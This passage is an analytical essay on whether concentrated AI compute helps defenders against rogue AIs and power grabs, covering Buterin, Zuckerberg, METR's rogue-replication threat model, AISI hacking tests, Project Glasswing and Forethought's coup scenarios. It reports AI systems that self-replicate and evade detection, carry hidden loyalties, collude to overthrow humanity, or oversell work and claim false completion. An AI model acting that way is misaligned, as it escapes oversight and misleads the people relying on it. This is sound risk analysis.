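Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, was more hopeful. In his late-2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed speeding up technologies that protect people ahead of those that help attackers. He later accepted in an interview with 80,000 Hours that attackers have the advantage in some fields, but thought stronger defences in others could make up for it. He said that cannons had made castles useless, but he wasn't sure that warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

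In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin applied this argument to the AI 2027 scenario. In one ending, the leading AI releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objected that the scenario has the attacker's technology improve enormously while everyone else's hardly changes. If the strongest AI could cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest could install air filters, ultraviolet lamps and virus sensors in buildings.

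He roughly estimated that better air might cut the spread of an airborne disease 4-fold, telling people immediately that they were infected 3-fold, and a stronger immune response 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these would cut it 18-fold, which he thought would stop even measles from spreading. The defences wouldn't have to be perfect, because an AI that already had a powerful position might not risk an attack with a high chance of partial failure.

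Buterin also expects software to favour defenders eventually, since developers can use AI to find and fix a program's flaws before they release it. If attackers alone had such an AI, they would find many flaws. To protect people from manipulation, he wants each person to have an AI on their own device that is loyal to them and only slightly weaker than the one trying to persuade them.

Buterin's defences require that local authorities outside the leading AI's control run physical security, that the AI can't hack all their defences at once, and that it doesn't control public information so completely that nobody tries to resist. His main concern is therefore how far ahead the leader is. He wrote that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". For this reason he supports spreading AI technology widely, but he also wants to slow the most dangerous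 work, perhaps through a treaty on advanced hardware.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). In that ending nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, so the personal defenders Buterin wants would not exist. Kokotajlo thought that even a rival company with a trustworthy AI would probably be too far behind if it trailed by six months. He also expected making AI safe to delay a company by more than three months.

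Others in the discussion disagreed about the six months. Tom Davidson thought the delay would be manageable because even a powerful AI would need years to build large-scale physical infrastructure. Abram Demski worried more about where the defences would come from. If the best AIs were all on the same side, they could quietly produce poor defensive technology, and having more AI companies might not help much if they all trained their models on similar data. Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned AIs might agree to overthrow humanity and share the proceeds.

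So far the gap between developers has been small, at most two months in early 2026 by the AI Futures Project's estimate. That supports Buterin's hope that other developers could keep up, but it doesn't address Demski's worry about whether any of their AIs would be trustworthy.

### Zuckerberg's two essays

In *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (July 2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that if everyone had similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more compute could keep bad actors with less compute in check. He gave the example of Meta's social networks, where the company uses large AI systems to stop people who often use smaller ones. At the time, the five largest owners of AI capacity, including Meta, had 63% of the world's total.

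Zuckerberg's essay accompanied the release of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. Publishing a model's weights lets attackers and defenders use the same model, but whoever has more compute can run more copies of it. Llama 3.1 405B is far too big for a single home graphics card, while a large company could run thousands of copies.

Critics told TIME that more compute might not be enough. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI said that defenders have to get lucky every time, since an attacker needs only one success. A virus can kill within days, but a treatment can take years to reach people. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that not all large actors are benevolent, and that an authoritarian state could use its AI to keep power.

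In August 2026, Zuckerberg again argued, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, that defenders would have more compute and could therefore get more intelligence from the same models, and that they would sometimes have better models too. He proposed that AI labs give the government early versions of new models during training and commit engineers to fixing critical systems. He recommended countering biological weapons by controlling dangerous materials and approving treatments faster.

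The essay's larger theme is that power should be spread among individuals. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg said he was more worried about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others discuss. This is in some tension with his account of security, in which defenders must always have more power and resources than those they keep in check. In practice, the organisations with that much compute are governments and companies like Meta.

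Zuckerberg also conceded that a self-improving AI could upset the balance. He wrote that such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt and then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute. Any lab that refused to let its AI work on improving itself would fall behind.

His answer is that Meta, other labs and cloud companies should build enough compute to do both. They would use enough of it for self-improvement to remain competitive and leave the large majority for people's own goals. He also considered whether several self-improving AIs could restrain each other, but saw no clear reason to expect AIs to be benevolent if people don't direct them. His plan still depends on the labs keeping up with one another and on self-improving AIs remaining under control.

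*Superintelligence is a dragon*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, criticised Zuckerberg's essay. The newsletter's author is engaged to an Anthropic employee. The article argued that Zuckerberg had redefined safety as a question of who has power, when developers already have trouble controlling their systems in tests. It also objected that he never explained how his approach would handle an engineered pandemic or another disaster that leaves no chance to learn from mistakes. Platformer noted that his policy proposals suit Meta's business. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

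### Putting numbers on the contest

A simple formula makes it easier to compare these arguments:

effective strength = compute × algorithmic efficiency × fraction used for the contest

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a system gets from each unit of compute. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, an attacker has 1 unit and uses all of it, and the defenders' efficiency is 1.

| Defenders' compute | Fraction they use for defence | Defenders' strength | Attacker's efficiency | Attacker's strength |
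|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100% | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| 99 | 10% | 9.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.99 | 10 | 10 |
| 99 | 10% | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 99 | 100% | 99 | 100 | 100 |

If defenders use only 1% of their 99 units of compute for defence, they roughly match an attacker with 1 unit. If the attacker's AI is also 10 times as efficient, they must use about 10% to match it. With Zuckerberg's 100-fold advantage, an attacker with 1% of the world's compute would be slightly stronger than everyone else combined, even if they used all their compute for defence.

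A weakness in Zuckerberg's answer is that it counts computing power used for other purposes as part of the defence. He wants people to direct most of the world's AI towards their own goals, and one of his examples is an agent that plans recipes for him and his daughter and orders the ingredients. That agent's computing power would count towards the defenders' 99 units, but it wouldn't help them unless someone could quickly switch it to defence. Epoch AI's estimates of who uses AI chips don't separate security work from other uses, so the fraction now going to defence is unknown.

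How much compute defenders need depends mainly on who the attacker is. The next table applies the formula to the roughly 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. It shows what fraction of everyone else's compute would be needed to match an attacker using all of its own.

| Attacker's compute | Equal efficiency | Attacker 10 times as efficient | Attacker 100 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
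| 10,000 H100e, such as a rented or hijacked cluster | 0.06% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 160,000 H100e, or 1% of the total | 1% | 10% | Impossible |
| 1.74 million H100e, as much as OpenAI used | 12% | Impossible | Impossible |

The defender argument looks strong against criminals and small groups. If an attacker had 10,000 H100e and used them 10 times as efficiently as the defenders used theirs, the defenders could still match the attacker with well under 1% of their capacity. The argument looks much weaker against an AI that has taken over a frontier lab's computers. With as much compute as OpenAI used, that AI would need to be only about 8 times as efficient as everyone else to match them, even if they used all their compute.

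During very rapid progress, even a short lead could produce a gap of that size. Suppose, for illustration, that the best AI's efficiency doubled every month and everyone else copied each improvement after a delay. A two-month delay would give the leader a 4-fold advantage, three months 8-fold and six months 64-fold. At that pace, a lab with OpenAI's share of compute would need a lead of about three months to be as strong as the rest of the world combined. If efficiency doubled only once a year, a three-month lead would give only a 19% advantage.

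The formula treats many weak systems as equal to one strong one, but a thousand copies of a poor chess player wouldn't beat a champion, though they might do better at checking a thousand programs for known kinds of bug. It also assumes that attacking and defending take the same amount of computing. If blocking an attack takes 10 times as much computing as carrying it out, the attacker in effect has a 10-fold efficiency advantage. Compute may help people design vaccines and air filters, but it can't replace them.

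### What concentration changes

Most of the defenders' compute in these calculations belongs to the five hyperscalers, so the hospitals, small firms and households that a dangerous AI might threaten would depend on those companies' help. For that help to be enough, the defenders need:

- models about as good as the attacker's
- AI they can trust
- enough warning to respond
- the ability to coordinate
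- attacks that cost no less than defending against them

Concentrated ownership probably helps defenders most by making coordination easier. Taylor's proof requires each group in the majority to be as well organised as the opponent it copies, though the whole majority doesn't have to act together. A cloud company with a million H100e can organise its machines this way much more easily than the owners of millions of gaming cards. Five companies could also agree on a common response more quickly than billions of people.

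Companies might not want to give up much capacity, because it earns them money from advertising and cloud customers. Meta plans to allocate its paid AI capacity by auction, so a hospital that needed extra protection during an attack might have to outbid people using AI for other things. Governments could require companies to reserve capacity for emergencies.

Large owners can also give defenders more warning, since a cloud company can watch its own machines for suspicious activity and disconnect a customer. But the company may get little warning if the attacker is an AI that it uses to run or monitor those machines. However quickly companies reacted, physical defences would still take time to install.

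Whether concentration gives defenders better models depends on who they are and whom they are defending against. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not followed Meta in releasing open models, and that Meta has struggled to keep up with them. If the attacker is a criminal with an open-weight model, a bank that rents a better model from one of the three has an advantage that a household relying on its own graphics card lacks. If the attacker is a lab's unreleased model, nobody outside the lab may have anything as good. Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous scenario is that leading labs train powerful models and keep them to themselves, and his proposal to share early versions would help governments most.

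Concentration could do the most harm where defenders have to trust their AI systems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. An AI that did this while checking a hospital's network could leave flaws that the staff believed it had fixed. Such carelessness is very different from joining an attack, but a defender who can't tell good work from bad may not notice either.

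If many defenders use the same model, one fault could affect them all at once. Suppose an attacker has 1% of the world's compute, and a model running on another 11%, about OpenAI's share, turns out to be helping the attacker. The defenders' share would fall from 99% to 88%, and the attacker's would rise to 12%. Using several labs' models would reduce this risk only if those models had different faults, and Demski's point about similar training data suggests they might have the same ones.

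Concentrated computing power can make defence easier when many people use the same software. A cloud company that finds a flaw can fix it once and protect thousands of customers, whereas businesses with their own servers each have to install the fix. But an attacker who finds the flaw first may be able to reach all those customers. Owning more chips helps much less in stopping a biological virus, because someone still has to make the vaccines and fit the air filters.

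## What recent cases show about attackers and defenders

No rogue AI has openly fought defenders who had far more compute, so the evidence so far comes from risk assessments, hacking tests and a year in which AI found software flaws much faster than people could fix them.

### A rogue AI on rented machines

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined the risk from AI agents that operate outside the labs and that nobody controls. These agents would earn money, spend it on compute and run more copies of themselves. METR thought they could multiply until they did the work of thousands or even millions of people, and it found no decisive barrier to this.

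METR's reasoning was mostly about money and detection. If the agents captured 5% of the income from one common kind of email fraud, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They would have plenty of hardware to buy, since METR estimated that gaming cards alone made up about 10% of the world's inference capacity. After talking to experts, METR concluded that the authorities would probably fail to find most of a competently hidden network.

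Prices from 2026 give an idea of the scale. Suppose the agents spent $300 million a year on compute at $2 per H100e-hour, roughly what long contracts cost:

$300 million ÷ ($2 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 17,000 H100e

At Karnofsky's rate of 10^14 operations per second per copy, those chips could run about 340,000 copies at full speed, and far fewer in practice. That is a large workforce, but it would use only about 0.1% of the AI capacity running at the end of 2025. If the contest depended only on compute, defenders could match it with about 0.1% of their own capacity. However, METR doubted that the authorities could find the machines, and more compute would not help much against clusters that nobody has located.

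Since 2024 it has become easier for an AI to start operating outside a lab. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly through basic weaknesses such as exposed passwords. Open-weight models, which can run outside a lab without being stolen or escaping, have also improved. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that they trailed the best closed models by about seven months in tests of attacking a simulated network. These results don't show that an AI can support itself and keep growing for months, which METR's larger numbers require.

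### A rogue AI inside a lab

A rogue AI that starts inside a lab doesn't have to earn money for computing power first. If it could use 1% of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025 without being detected, it would have about 17,000 H100e, as much as the outside agents could rent for $300 million a year.

METR judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that AI agents inside leading developers could plausibly have started small deployments without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

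The main protection in this case is the lab's control over its own machines. The lab can monitor them, cut their network connections and switch them off, none of which takes much compute. The rest of the world's chips would matter only if the AI kept control of the lab's machines or escaped from them.

### Breaking into a network for $168

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which it measures how far an AI can get without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the institute's small, weakly defended range. AISI reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built harder ranges, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest one so far.

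AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy range with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted weak path for the model to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

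Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses three conditions that made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking with the public version. No security team was there to notice the intrusion and respond during those 15 hours. A setup error also gave the model a head start.

Safeguards can prevent people from using a capable AI model for hacking. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34 of 50 hacking tasks with its safeguards off, but the safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 at the first prompt, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so this protection lasts only until open-weight models become as capable.

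How much a security team would have changed the result is harder to judge. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders, because models may soon solve every test that lacks them. Results on real software suggest that models still cannot break the hardest targets. The security firm Irregular asked the weaker of the two GPT-6 Astra models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" class.

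Even with these reservations, the attack's low cost is a problem for arguments based on total compute. At $2 per H100e-hour, $168 pays for 84 H100e-hours, enough to run five or six H100s for the length of the attack. An attacker with 10,000 H100e, well under 0.1% of the world's running capacity, could make nearly 3,000 such attempts a day if it had a model this good. The rest of the world's capacity protects the victim only if somebody is using part of it to defend that network.

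Defenders can also take advantage of the low price. A hospital could have a model attack its network every week for less than $9,000 a year, then close the gaps it found. AISI reports that its staff did something similar on a test version of its research platform, using several models over two weeks to find and fix a number of real faults, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. However, a hospital may well be able to afford the compute but have nobody who can make the repairs.

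### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to give defenders a head start. Anthropic launched it in April 2026, when it considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. It gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so they could find flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Within about a month, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By July, the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds.

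Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone can use and which often depend on volunteers. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 62%, and most of the rest were real but less severe. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects, which had fixed 75 of them. Some volunteers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

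The backlog then grew. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that by the end of November Anthropic had identified 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and confirmed fixes for 629, or 12%. Earlier that month, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The two sources clearly count different things, but on either count at least seven in eight flaws had no confirmed fix.

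These figures leave out most of what Glasswing's partners did. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own software without announcing it. Organisations do seem to fix their own code much faster. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Users of its code-scanning product fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic says these fixes were faster largely because the customers could change their code directly, without going through volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

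More compute would not have removed this delay. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds in open-source software take two weeks to fix on average. If finding one took 15.4 hours, as long as the median attack on Zero Energy, doubling the compute and halving the search time would shorten the whole process by about 2%. AI can write fixes too, but someone still has to check them because they can introduce new risks, according to findings from two security companies cited by The Hacker News.

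Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks this difference between attack and defence is fundamental. An attacking AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds and loses little when it fails. A defending AI works on live systems, often can't tell whether it has succeeded, and may cause the shutdown it was supposed to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each risky action and take responsibility for it. In terms of the formula for effective strength, much of the compute devoted to defence may sit idle until someone approves an action.

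### The race to install a fix

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

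| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Find a way in | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 15.4 hours (median) |
| Write a fix | Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview | Two weeks (average) |
| Give users time to install it before publishing details | Usual practice in the software industry | About 45 days |
| Attack machines without the fix | PHP decoy servers | Five days or less |

The usual 45 days look far too long if attackers need only five. A published fix shows which part of the code was faulty, and AI can use that to shorten the time attackers need. Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, and the NCSC now wants organisations to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A cloud company with good engineers may manage that, but a small firm with one old server may not hear about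 the flaw in time. How quickly either firm installs fixes doesn't depend much on how many AI chips it has.

For most of 2026 the defenders seemed to be ahead. Software makers released fixes at a record rate over the summer, and by September officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in its core in a single month. Experts still hadn't observed a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

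Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency blamed hacking software combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses involved were new, which probably explains why the two statements seem to disagree. Attackers can do more damage with old flaws without exploiting the ones AI has just found.

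Defenders' head start can also be short. If open-weight models trail by seven months, a model like Mythos Preview would have been freely available by about November 2026, when most of the flaws Mythos Preview had found in open-source software still had no confirmed fix. The lag could be longer for such a large advance, and AISI warned that its earlier measurements of the gap could not be used to predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview.

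### Why biology may be different

A software fix can be copied to a million machines for almost nothing, but each dose of a vaccine has to be manufactured, shipped and injected. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until 18 December. Trials, manufacturing and review took up nearly all of that time, so even if AI had produced the design instantly, it would have shortened the wait by less than 1%. Most of the world's population waited until well into 2021 or later for a first dose.

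AI might shorten some of those steps, for example by predicting which designs will fail. But researchers still have to follow people for weeks or months to see whether a vaccine is safe and effective. Meanwhile, the disease spreads without any further effort from the attacker. The deaths it causes can't be undone, whereas a company can often restore its computers from backups after a cyberattack.

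An attacker also needs materials, equipment and someone with practical skill, and no amount of compute can replace those. Governments and suppliers can therefore try to stop an attack before it begins, in ways that have no real counterpart in software. People can also install the air filters and virus sensors that Buterin recommends without knowing which disease is coming. Both kinds of protection have to be in place beforehand.

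### Results for and against the defender argument

Glasswing is the best evidence for the defender argument. Organisations with early access to a better model found a very large number of flaws, and attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued ones that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. The absence of mass attacks in the PHP case and the speed with which companies fixed their own code also support the argument. But in all these cases defenders benefited from having good models early and being able to change the software. None of the cases shows that defenders did better because they had more chips than the attackers.

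The results against the argument bear more directly on compute. GPT-6.2 Astra needed so little compute to break into a hardened network that having only a tiny share of the world's total would hardly limit an attacker, and a shortage of people held up much of the defenders' work. The AISI test does not show how the same attack would go against a security team with its own AI. A fairer test of the defender argument would give both sides equally good models, give the defenders 10 or 100 times as much compute, and measure how often they kept the attacker out.

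## Concentrated compute and the danger that a few people take power

The defender argument works only if the people who hold most of the world's compute use it to protect everyone else. They might use it to take control instead. In the past, anyone seizing power needed officials to pass on orders and soldiers to follow them, and enough refusals could stop the attempt. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI better than top human experts would remove this limit, because whoever controlled the chips would have a workforce they didn't need to persuade.

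That workforce could be very large. At Karnofsky's rate of 10^14 operations per second per copy, the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could run about 35 million copies at full speed. An AI can work 168 hours a week and most people work about 40, so those copies would work as many hours as 147 million people. At a tenth of full speed, they would still match nearly 15 million people, several times the civilian staff of the US federal government. They would need robots to do physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour but could eventually cost less than $1.

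### Three routes to a coup

AI that openly obeys one leader could replace people who would have refused an illegal order. In a scenario from Forethought, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival grows. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders but never specify which takes priority, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders.

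This danger depends very little on compute share, and far more on how widely the military uses AI systems and whose orders those systems put first. The US has about 1.3 million active-duty military personnel. Running one AI copy for each of them would take 1.3 × 10^20 operations per second, or 65,000 H100 equivalents, about 0.4% of the AI capacity running at the end of 2025. A government could rent that much from a single cloud company.

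AI could also have a hidden loyalty. Forethought's main example starts inside an AI company:

1. The chief executive replaces the company's engineers with AI that follows instructions.
2. The executive tells this AI to make the next generation secretly loyal to him.
3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor.
4. The military buys systems that the company's AI designed, tests them and finds nothing wrong.
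5. The systems carry out a coup when the executive gives the order.

Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they get a chance to act on them, although Forethought said in 2025 that this deception was basic and easy to discover. An army that owned every chip it used would still be at risk, because the hidden loyalty is in the model. Compute share matters indirectly, because if only one company can afford to train the best models, outside auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are checking, and no other developer will have an equally good model that could be used to watch for betrayal.

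Exclusive access to the best AI depends most on compute. Forethought expects fewer companies to stay at the frontier as training costs rise. The first company to automate AI research could get further ahead and use its lead to buy more chips, and a government might merge several projects for security. Access could also narrow within a company if executives demanded versions without safeguards and moved compute to their own projects. One per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 could run about 350,000 copies of an AI model.

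A mild form of exclusive access already exists. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic decided which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview.

People with exclusive access might not need any position in the military, because they could hack its autonomous weapons or build their own. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its research, earns trillions of dollars and fills factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots build thousands of small drones and takes over the capital. This route would take far more compute than the first two, as well as years of construction or extremely fast progress. Forethought thinks the plotters could keep it secret because no human workers would be there to report them, but power lines and deliveries to the factories would be hard to hide.

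Forethought calls the risk alarmingly high but doesn't give a probability. Its scenarios require AI far more capable than any that existed when it wrote, and most require a heavily automated military. Hacking, one of the abilities they depend on, has clearly improved, as GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the Zero Energy range show. Coups also don't need overwhelming force. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and in some of them a few battalions were enough because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

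### Slower concentration

Hadshar has also described how power could concentrate gradually, without a coup. In this scenario, a few people grow so rich from AI that everyone else loses bargaining power, while the public becomes less able to understand what is happening and therefore to resist it.

If AI takes over most of the work, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages could tax a few AI companies instead. It would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, and they could no longer put pressure on it by going on strike. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that get their revenue from oil or minerals become less accountable to the public.

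In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe how the same companies could influence what people believe. If most people got their news and advice through AI, whoever controlled it could censor facts, spread falsehoods or choose what each person saw. They call concentration extreme only if a small group disempowers most people and nobody can reverse it. AI could make that more likely by removing some of the usual causes of political change, such as the need to keep allies loyal.

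Owning chips matters more for gaining wealth than for staging a coup. SpaceX earns a large rent from Anthropic, even though SpaceX's own AI lab is smaller than Anthropic. Whoever runs the AI that people consult has influence over public understanding, and OpenAI has this influence without owning the hardware.

The evidence for this gradual route is weaker than the reasoning. Stead and Hobbs propose a way to classify the risks but do not measure whether people are losing power. A company can also become very rich without controlling a government. Open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by months limit what AI companies can charge and give people a second source of advice.

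### Measuring the concentration

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each company's percentage share and adds the results. The index equals 10,000 for a monopoly and 1,000 for ten companies of equal size. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

The table applies the index to Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. Ownership shares are out of 20 million H100e, and usage shares are out of the 16 million that were running. Google's and Meta's usage includes advertising and other internal work.

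| Company | Share owned | Squared | Share used | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 625 | 14.3% | 204 |
| Microsoft | 17% | 289 | Unknown | |
| Amazon | 12.5% | 156 | Unknown | |
| Meta | 11.5% | 132 | 11.3% | 128 |
| Oracle | 5% | 25 | Unknown | |
| CoreWeave | 4.3% | 18 | Unknown | |
| SpaceX | 2.8% | 8 | 3.9% | 15 |
| OpenAI | About 0% | 0 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Anthropic | About 0% | 0 | 7.4% | 55 |
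| Total | | 1,253 | | 521 |

Smaller companies add little to the index for ownership, which would be between 1,250 and 1,300 if no other owner had more than 2%. A market with eight equal owners would be about as concentrated. The index for use is less certain because the table is missing over half the capacity in use. If no other user had more than 5%, it would be between 520 and 780, equivalent to 13 to 19 equal users.

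By the usual standard, ownership was moderately concentrated and use was not concentrated. Stead and Hobbs make a more worrying claim, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI estimates their combined share at about 55%. Two-thirds is close to Epoch AI's older figure for the five largest owners, so Stead and Hobbs may have mistakenly applied that figure to these three.

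The result depends heavily on the definition of the market. Among the five frontier labs, the concentration index for compute use is about 2,200, which counts as highly concentrated. This is the better measure if the danger comes from the best models, because a company that uses its chips to recommend videos can't quickly rival OpenAI.

The index is also much higher among suppliers. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Those shares alone imply an index of at least 6,900 for AI chips and 8,100 for advanced chip manufacturing.

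Two changes would make the current pattern look much more dangerous. If OpenAI and Anthropic together reached 84% of use, as they would after five years at the growth rates in Epoch AI's calculation, the index would be about 3,650. If a government merged the five frontier labs into one project, their contribution to the index would rise from about 325 to 1,470, even if no one bought more chips.

The index was designed to show whether companies can raise prices, so it misses much of what matters for political power. It counts Google as one owner whether a thousand employees or one executive can direct its chips. It doesn't measure the quality of each company's models or whether rivals would cooperate. It also treats the five hyperscalers as independent, although all of them are subject to the US government. If that government could command all five, their combined 71% would count as a single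 share and add about 5,000 to the index.

### Rivals and landlords

Companies have a strong reason to stop a rival from taking over a country, since they could lose everything they own. If their AI is nearly as good as the rival's, they can also help the government find hidden loyalties and defend its networks. This is part of the balance of power that Zuckerberg hopes for. The small gap between the leading developers in early 2026 suggests that such a balance existed then.

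But rivals can act only if they know what is happening. When Forethought wrote its report, no rule required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. Forethought expects the number of frontier companies to shrink, because developing AI costs a huge amount up front, while serving another customer costs little. It concludes that having several equally capable companies would reduce the risk, but that the risk would remain serious. Rivalry offers even less protection against a head of state, because companies compete for the government's business.

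Companies that rent computing power to a lab can restrain it more directly, by switching off the machines it uses. If SpaceX had reclaimed Colossus 1 soon after Anthropic rented it, Anthropic would have lost roughly a fifth of its computing power, assuming the rest was about what it had at the end of 2025. It would have kept the rest, because it also rents from Amazon, Google and others. Several of these companies would have to act together to stop a lab completely.

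Cloud companies would also need a reason to cut off a tenant. They lose rent when they end a lease, and they may not know what the tenant is doing. SpaceX and Google compete with Anthropic, so they could cut off its computing power to weaken it even if it had done nothing wrong. When the same company owns and uses the computing power, as with Google DeepMind, there is no outside landlord to intervene.

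### Chipmakers and power suppliers

Anyone who wanted to hold power through AI would keep needing new chips, which gives Nvidia and TSMC some control, but cutting off supply takes effect slowly. If OpenAI had lost access to new chips at the end of 2025, it would have kept the ones it was using. With world capacity growing 2.6-fold a year, its share would have fallen from 11% to about 4% after a year. Such a cutoff would badly weaken a company trying to keep its lead, but it would not stop a coup planned for the next month.

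Cutting off electricity to data centres takes effect at once. At the end of 2025 OpenAI's computers needed 1.9 gigawatts, more than backup generators could easily replace. Data centres that burn gas on site are less exposed, but they still need a gas supply.

Both kinds of supplier are a better check on a company than on a government, because a government may be able to order them to keep supplying it. A chipmaker that could decide who gets AI would be another small group with a great deal of power.

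### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government put severe pressure on Anthropic, a leading AI lab, without owning the lab's computers. The facts come mainly from Judge Rita Lin's ruling on Anthropic's claims, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The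 threats were inconsistent, because the second implied that national security depended on a company the first would label a danger to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Taken literally, the ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and supplied most of Anthropic's computing power. The government could therefore have cut Anthropic off from that computing power without seizing any chips.

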